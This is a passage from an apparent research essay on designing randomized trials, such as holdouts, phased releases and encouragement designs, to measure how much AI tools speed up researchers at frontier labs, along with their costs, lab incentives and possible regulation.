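This delay can't exceed T × *h*, or 9 days in the example, however good the tools are, because that is what the lab would lose if the control group did no work for the whole 90 days. By the same logic, a holdout of 100 researchers delays the lab less than moving 100 researchers to other work for the same period, and Anthropic is moving more than 100 people with no announced end date.

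These few days are similar to the modeled delay from the pretraining postponement (2 to 3 days) and well below that from the 14-day wait (2 to 4 weeks). The comparison is rough, because Lifland's figures are delays to future milestones while the formula counts days of current research. Anthropic also expects the wait to make AI development safer, and may hope that other companies will follow its example, whereas a holdout would give it only a better estimate of uplift. Anthropic might therefore not accept as long a delay for measurement as for safety, but its decision to wait makes it hard to argue that a delay of three or four days is out of the question.

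### When the cost is higher or lower

The formula averages the loss over the whole lab, but one team's delay may hold up the others. Suppose ten teams must each finish a component before the next training run can start, and one of the teams is the control group. With *u* at 1.5, that team falls 90 × 0.5/1.5 = 30 days behind. Averaged over ten teams, this is the 3 days the formula gives, but the training run could start up to 30 days late. The lab could exempt teams like this one, but then it would learn nothing about the uplift on its most important work.

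*h* should be the control group's share of the lab's valuable work, which can differ from its share of the headcount. If the lottery happens to pick key staff, so that 10% of researchers do 20% of that work, the delay doubles. Resignations would add to the delay. If a lab of 200 researchers takes six months to replace one who leaves, it loses 180/200, or 0.9 days of the whole lab's work. Three resignations over the loss of AI tools would nearly double a 3-day delay.

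A holdout slows progress less when research has other bottlenecks. For example, if experiments are already waiting for computing power, colleagues who keep their AI tools can use whatever computing power the slower researchers leave free. The next table compares the basic formula with a model that weights labor and computing power equally, as Cotra's calculation does. Both columns assume a 10% holdout for 90 days.

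| Researchers' speed-up from AI (*u*) | Delay if progress depends only on researchers' work | Delay if computing power counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.8 days | 0.4 days |
| 1.5 | 3.0 days | 1.5 days |
| 2 | 4.5 days | 2.3 days |
| 4 | 6.8 days | 3.4 days |
| 10 | 8.1 days | 4.1 days |

A lab has to distinguish its overall speed-up from its researchers' speed-up. In the second model, the overall speed-up is the square root of the researchers' speed-up, so a lab that progresses twice as fast has researchers who get four times as much done. The lab then loses 3.4 days to the holdout, rather than the 4.5 days it would calculate by putting its overall speed-up of 2 into the basic formula.

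It is uncertain how tightly computing power constrains AI research. *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that an AI company with a tenth of the computing power for research would go through takeoff about 6 times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. That suggests a strong dependence on computing power, although some of it would be running automated researchers rather than experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further, with a model in which better algorithms depend only on computing power for experiments. In that model, a holdout wouldn't slow the lab down, but AI tools wouldn't speed it up either, even if its researchers felt they were working faster. By contrast, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, according to Lorica.

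### Why the cost grows with the effect

The lab loses the same output it is trying to measure. In the formula, *u* − 1 is the gap between treated and control researchers, so the more the tools help, the more output the lab loses in a holdout.

Noncompliance reduces the time a lab loses for the same reason. In the invented lab, half of the 200 researchers are told to work without AI for 60 days. If they all comply, they average 100 points while the researchers with AI average 136, and the lab loses 60 × 0.5 × 36/136, or about 8 days. If 60% of the controls use AI anyway, the gap shrinks to 6 points and the lab loses 1.3 days. If all the controls used AI, the lab would lose no time, but the holdout would be worthless.

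Nobody knows *u* before the trial, so the decision to run one depends on what the lab's leaders believe *u* to be. If they think AI has made their researchers 10% faster, they'll expect to lose less than a day from a 10% holdout lasting 90 days. If they think it has made them ten times as fast, they'll expect to lose more than a week. The leaders who think AI helps most therefore have the strongest reason to refuse, much like the METR developers who held back tasks.

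However, they may not need such a large trial. The number of controls needed to distinguish an effect from zero is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Measured against output without AI, the gain is twice as large when *u* is 2 as when it is 1.5. With the same amount of noise, a quarter as many controls would be enough, and the delay would be about 1.1 days rather than 3. If the noise grows in proportion to output, the lab would need about a third as many controls, and the delay would be about 1.5 days. These reductions don't apply to a lab that already believes the effect is large and wants to know whether *u* is 2 or 2.2.

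## Trial designs a frontier lab might accept

A lab that refuses to take AI away from its researchers for months might still agree to a smaller trial. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed that AI companies and outside organizations run randomized trials on AI research tasks. Other designs would fit into a lab's normal work.

### People, AI and teams on the same tasks

The proposed trials compare people without AI, AI systems without people, and teams of both on matched tasks, such as reproducing a published result or choosing which research idea to test. The organizers decide in advance what people in the mixed teams may do, such as whether they can redirect the AI or take over part of a task.

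Suppose people working alone score 40, AI alone scores 55, and people working with AI score 70. AI then adds 30 points to what people can do, and people add 15 points to what AI can do. A holdout group could estimate something like the 30-point gain from adding AI, but not the 15-point gain from adding people, which would fall toward zero as AI got closer to replacing researchers.

Chan and colleagues rate these trials as moderately feasible. Skilled participants are expensive, and someone must design the rules for teamwork and run every group on matching tasks. If results for human experts already exist, adding an AI-only group costs very little. They rate staff surveys as highly feasible because a company needs only some simple questions and a regular schedule, but the answers are subjective.

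Participants give up AI for an exercise rather than for their jobs, which is the main difference from a holdout. That makes the trial cheap and easy to supervise, but it leaves out much of what researchers do, such as coordinating projects and working toward unclear goals. The choice of tasks could also affect the results, since Chan and colleagues expect long, ambiguous problems to favor teams and well-defined ones to favor AI working alone. A lab therefore couldn't use the results to work out how much its daily output would fall without AI.

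Chan and colleagues also want to know whether AI helps capabilities research more than safety research. If half the tasks are of each kind, estimating the difference between the two effects as precisely as the overall effect takes four times as many participants, because the difference has twice the standard error.

### Releasing a tool in random order

In a phased release, everyone gets the tool eventually and a lottery decides who goes first. Alibaba's 17-day holdout worked roughly like this. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, describe a larger example, with 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters:

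1. Before the lottery, each professor wrote a plan for using AI in the course and chose how to measure learning.
2. The researchers grouped similar classes, mostly in twos and threes, and randomly assigned about half of each group to start immediately. The others had to wait until the next time they taught the course.
3. The researchers compared how much exam scores had changed from previous years in the two sets of classes.
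4. Control professors could then start using their own AI tools, and all of them did.

The professors' tools raised exam scores by 0.26 standard deviations in the class-level analysis (95% interval 0.02 to 0.51). Professors had to design something beyond the AI that students already used on their own, so the estimate measures what these tools added, not the benefit of AI as a whole.

Two of the 29 classes assigned to start immediately didn't really do so. One professor ran out of time to make the AI accurate enough, and the other didn't tell students enough about it. Li and colleagues left both classes out of their main analysis, which partly undoes the randomization, but instrumental-variables estimates that included both classes gave similar results.

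The control professors had little to resent. They got the same technical support as the others from the start and knew they would get the intervention later. They also didn't have to give anything up, because the trial accepted only courses that hadn't yet systematically integrated AI. Three classes withdrew, but before learning their assignment.

A lab could do the same with a new internal agent. Suppose it has 20 teams and gives the agent to ten of them nine weeks before the rest, so the average wait across all 20 is four and a half weeks. Releasing it to five teams at a time, three weeks apart, gives the same average wait, but the groups with and without the agent are then unequal in size for six of the nine weeks. If the analyst compares teams within each three-week period, the staggered release gives about 17% less information than the two-step release. Very short waves are worse, as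 the electronics manufacturer's six-week release of GitHub Copilot showed.

The comparison measures the benefit of the new agent over whatever the waiting teams already have. Some treated teams will ignore the agent and some waiting teams may borrow it, so the lab needs usage logs to estimate the effect on teams that use it only when assigned it (the complier effect). The lab should also train people on the first day, since Microsoft lost months of useful data by sending reminders late. Once the last team has the agent, the lab can no longer see whether the benefit grows with practice.

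One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thinks researchers underuse phased releases. Companies often can't give a new technology to everyone at once, so studying the release adds little cost. A lab would still have to give up choosing which teams get the technology first. If it starts with the most eager teams, as a manager might prefer, the study will again compare enthusiasts with everyone else.

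### Withholding only the newest model

A lab could also let everyone keep their current tools and use a lottery to decide who gets its newest model. Control researchers would go without an improvement they had not yet received, which should be much easier to accept than losing AI altogether.

This design also reduces contamination. Companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it, and OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months. During that time, a control researcher can't get the same model on her phone. She could still ask a treated colleague for help or use a rival's model that is just as good.

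The trial measures the new model's gain over the old one, which may be small. But a lab could repeat the trial with each release and multiply the results. If four successive models each made researchers 15% faster than the one before, the total gain would be 1.15⁴, or about 1.75 times. With a standard error of 5 percentage points in each trial, the 95% interval would run from roughly 1.5 to 2.1.

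The total would leave out everything AI contributed before the first trial. It would also be too low if people need longer than the trial to learn what a new model can do. Multiplying the gains to get the total may also be wrong if researchers use each model for different work.

Models can also change during a trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version, but labs constantly try new variants internally. If the lab updates both groups' models halfway through, the comparison is still fair but no longer compares two particular models. If it updates only the treated group's model, the estimate covers a series of models.

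Anthropic could add such a trial to its 14-day waiting period by giving the model to a random half of its capabilities researchers on day 15 and to the rest two weeks later. If the new model makes them 10% faster, Anthropic would lose about 0.6 days of research to the extra wait.

### Encouraging use without restricting access

In an encouragement design, everyone keeps access to AI tools. A lottery determines only who gets extra encouragement to use them, such as training or a bigger budget for running agents.

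Suppose 70% of the researchers without training use AI, compared with 85% of those with it, and the trained group produces 3 points more output on average. Then:

*complier estimate = 3 / (0.85 − 0.70) = 20 points*

The 20 points apply only to the 15% of staff who use AI because of the training. Another 70% would have used it anyway, and 15% don't use it even after training. The trial provides no evidence about the gains of the 70%, who probably account for most of the lab's uplift.

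The estimate is also wrong if training helps people who were already using AI. If it makes each of them 1 point more productive, they account for 0.7 of the 3 points. The true effect on compliers is then 2.3 / 0.15, or about 15 points. Replacing the training with a simple reminder would avoid most of this problem, because a reminder is unlikely to make anyone better at using AI.

A trial may also have too few researchers to give a precise estimate. In the invented lab, the difference between two groups of 100 had a standard error of 4 points. The lab would need about 1,400 researchers across both groups for a 3-point difference to be two standard errors from zero.

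At a frontier lab, nearly everyone already uses AI, so encouragement could change only how much they use it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites an OpenAI report that its research organization uses 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. Suppose a lab gives some researchers a bigger AI budget, their use rises from 5.7 to 8.2 agent workdays, and their output rises by 5 points. Each extra agent workday then adds an average of 2 points. Each of the first 5.7 is probably worth more, since researchers presumably give agents the most useful jobs first, but the trial can't measure their value. A bigger budget might also take computing power from the control group, which would exaggerate the gain.

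### Short paid blocks and fixed tasks

When METR lost confidence in its second developer trial, it listed six other ways to study productivity. Three of them don't require withholding AI from anyone: observing how developers use AI, surveying them, and testing what agents can do on their own. METR thinks surveys could be useful if they are carefully worded and combined with studies of how people spend their time. But none of the three directly shows what the same people would have done without AI.

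The other three are experiments. One is a shorter, more intense trial, possibly with higher pay, so that more people agree to take part and follow the rules. A lab could ask researchers to work without AI for three days and pay them double. If each researcher earns $30,000 a month, the bonus for 100 of them would be about $430,000. Three days is also short enough to supervise people closely, although a researcher with a deadline might refuse whatever the pay.

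Such a trial measures the effect of suddenly losing AI, which may differ from the effect of working without it for months. People who haven't written code by hand for a year may be slow at first, which would make AI look more useful. As in a longer holdout, they may also put off the jobs they most want AI for. The lab should therefore have them list their tasks beforehand.

Each researcher could also do one block with AI and one without, in random order. Two professors in the university trial did something similar over two terms. This design is fair to everyone, and it removes lasting differences between people from the comparison. But if the block with AI comes first, the code that agents wrote during it will still be available in the second block.

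Another of METR's options is to give everyone the same task. Developers then can't hold back the tasks on which they most want AI, and the organizers can score unfinished work. METR's pilot comparing two models used a fixed task, and Chan and colleagues' proposal is a version of this idea. But the task may not resemble the participants' real work. An agent's knowledge of a lab's own code might be one of its main benefits, and a standard task wouldn't measure that benefit.

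### Randomizing tasks, people or teams

METR's last option is to randomize developers, so that each one uses AI for everything or for nothing. This reduces the incentive to hold back particular tasks. But METR expects more developers to refuse, because those in the control group would have to give up AI completely. The results would also be less precise, since differences between developers would add noise.

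For example, suppose 50 people each do ten tasks. Output varies by 60% from task to task and by 30% from person to person. If the lab randomizes tasks, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. If it randomizes people, the standard error is about 10, and the lab needs three and a half times as many people to bring it down to 5.

Randomizing tasks would work badly in a lab where one person supervises many agents. A researcher could write one program by hand while agents work on another, then copy what the agents learned. The AI evaluation guidelines recommend choosing the unit of randomization to match how people affect one another. In a lab, that often means randomizing whole teams, as Li and colleagues did with whole classes. Randomizing teams keeps most of the sharing within a group, but a lab may have only 20 or 30 teams, so the estimate will be too imprecise to detect an effect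 unless it is large.

### What each design costs

The next table shows the cost of each design, calculated with the formula for a holdout. It assumes that AI doubles researchers' speed, that a new agent or model adds another 10%, and that progress depends only on researchers' work.

| Design | What people give up | Delay to the lab | Likely effect on morale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full holdout | 10% of researchers lose all AI for 90 days | 4.5 days | Bad, especially for heavy users |
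| Randomized tasks | 10% lose AI on half their tasks for 90 days | 3 days | Fairer, but people still lose AI |
| Phased release | Half wait nine weeks for a new agent | 2.9 days, or almost nothing if the lab would have staggered the release anyway | Mild impatience |
| Newest model withheld | 20% wait six weeks | 0.8 days | Mild, unless the new model is much better |
| Fixed tasks | 10% leave their normal work for three days | 0.3 days | Small |
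| Short paid blocks | 10% lose all AI for three days | 0.15 days | Small if people volunteer |
| Encouragement | Nobody loses anything | Time spent on training | Little, though people without a bigger budget may complain |

Only the full holdout, randomized tasks and short blocks compare a lab's ordinary work with and without AI. The other designs cost less than a full holdout but answer different questions. A lab could combine designs, for example by using phased releases to measure the gain from each new model and running a short block once a year to estimate the total gain.

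### Why a lab might agree

The evidence would be useful to the lab itself. Agents use computing power that could go to experiments, and an estimate of their benefit would help managers decide how much of it to give them. Anthropic's safety policy also depends on how much AI is speeding up its research, and the company and its reviewers have disagreed about the answer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A trial would replace one of the guesses in this argument with a measurement, though it wouldn't settle the argument alone, because individual researchers can speed up by a different amount than the whole lab does.

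Labs have also started letting in outsiders who could check a trial. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to get access similar to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. An embedded evaluator could run the lottery, keep the original list of assignments, inspect the usage logs and publish the estimate. The lab then couldn't quietly move its best researchers between groups or drop the people who broke the rules.

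METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny. Apollo plans to have six people at OpenAI for four months. Either visit could fit a six-week trial of a new model if the lab released one at the right time.

But current agreements aren't designed for this. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, not research speed. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If control researchers admitted using AI, an evaluator under the same rule might be unable to report how many did. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to accept no payment that depends on their findings.

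### Why a lab might refuse

Lost speed is a strong objection to a full holdout but a weak one to most other designs. If a researcher normally gets 5.7 agent workdays of help each day, and each agent workday is worth even a fifth of a day of her own work, losing that help would cut her output by more than half. Waiting a few weeks for a slightly better model would reduce her output far less.

Secrecy is a more general problem. According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions were meant to keep confidential information from helping other developers move faster. A trial showing which tools help most, and on what work, would produce that kind of information. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release.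 A lab that keeps a model internal is unlikely to publish details of how much the model helps.

A single overall figure would reveal much less than results for each team. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk at Anthropic, and it had the right to disclose that there were redactions. A lab might therefore let an evaluator publish the main estimate, the take-up in each group and a description of the design, while keeping the team results private.

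Secrecy also means that the lack of published trials doesn't prove that labs haven't run any. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees, three of which were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. Despite repeated attempts, they could get only one person from an AI company to talk to them.

Publishing could hurt a lab whatever the result. Chan and colleagues note that if teams did much better than AI alone, the result could undermine marketing claims about agents, while a result in AI's favor could stoke fears about unemployment or an uncontrollable acceleration. A large uplift might also bring a company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy. Labs therefore have a reason to run trials privately and publish only the convenient results. They could avoid suspicion by committing to publish before they know the result, but they would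 then be committing when they know least about how damaging it might be.

Staff might refuse a full holdout, as many of METR's developers refused to work without AI. Staff have much less reason to refuse a phased release of a new tool, unless the newest model is so much better that waiting for it puts a researcher at a serious disadvantage. Colleagues who already had the model would then get results first, and the lab would come under pressure to end the wait early, as Microsoft did with Copilot.

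A lab probably has good enough reasons to accept a randomized release of a new model, particularly if an evaluator can protect the sensitive details. A 90-day holdout from all AI is much harder to justify to its managers or staff.

### Whether regulators could require a trial

Three existing frameworks are closely related to this subject, according to Delaney and colleagues, but none requires a randomized trial. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to assess several sources of risk, including the ability to automate AI research. All three leave developers a lot of discretion about what to put in their reports, and the two state laws set no minimum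 standard for the risk management plans.

Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies report comparisons of people, AI and teams on matched research tasks, along with a long list of other items that includes surveys and spending on AI. They don't expect every report to include every item, but they want companies to explain what they leave out. If regulators adopted that standard, a lab without a trial would at least have to say why. They would also let companies reuse recent results, so a lab wouldn't need to run a new trial every quarter.

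A legislature could go further and require a randomized estimate whenever a company starts using a much more capable model internally. If the rule covered every competing lab, none would fall behind its rivals by obeying it. Amodei makes the same argument for a mandatory waiting period. The lab could report the result confidentially. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting several other sensitive measures to governments confidentially, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public.

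Requiring a good trial would be much harder. A lab that wanted to report a small uplift could give the treated group a new agent but barely tell them about it, so that few would use it. Microsoft unintentionally got a small intent-to-treat estimate this way. The lab could also choose an outcome that AI hardly affects, or let people in the control group get access. A rule would therefore have to require labs to register the outcome in advance, report take-up in both groups, and have someone independent run the lottery.

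Even then, a regulator couldn't make researchers cooperate. In the university trial, which had ethical approval covering all 19 institutions, professors volunteered and students could decline to share their individual data. Researchers forced by law to give up AI might be more resentful than those persuaded by their employer, and they could easily use AI in secret. Requiring labs to randomize the order in which researchers get new releases would avoid most of these problems, because it would affect only who waits and for how long.
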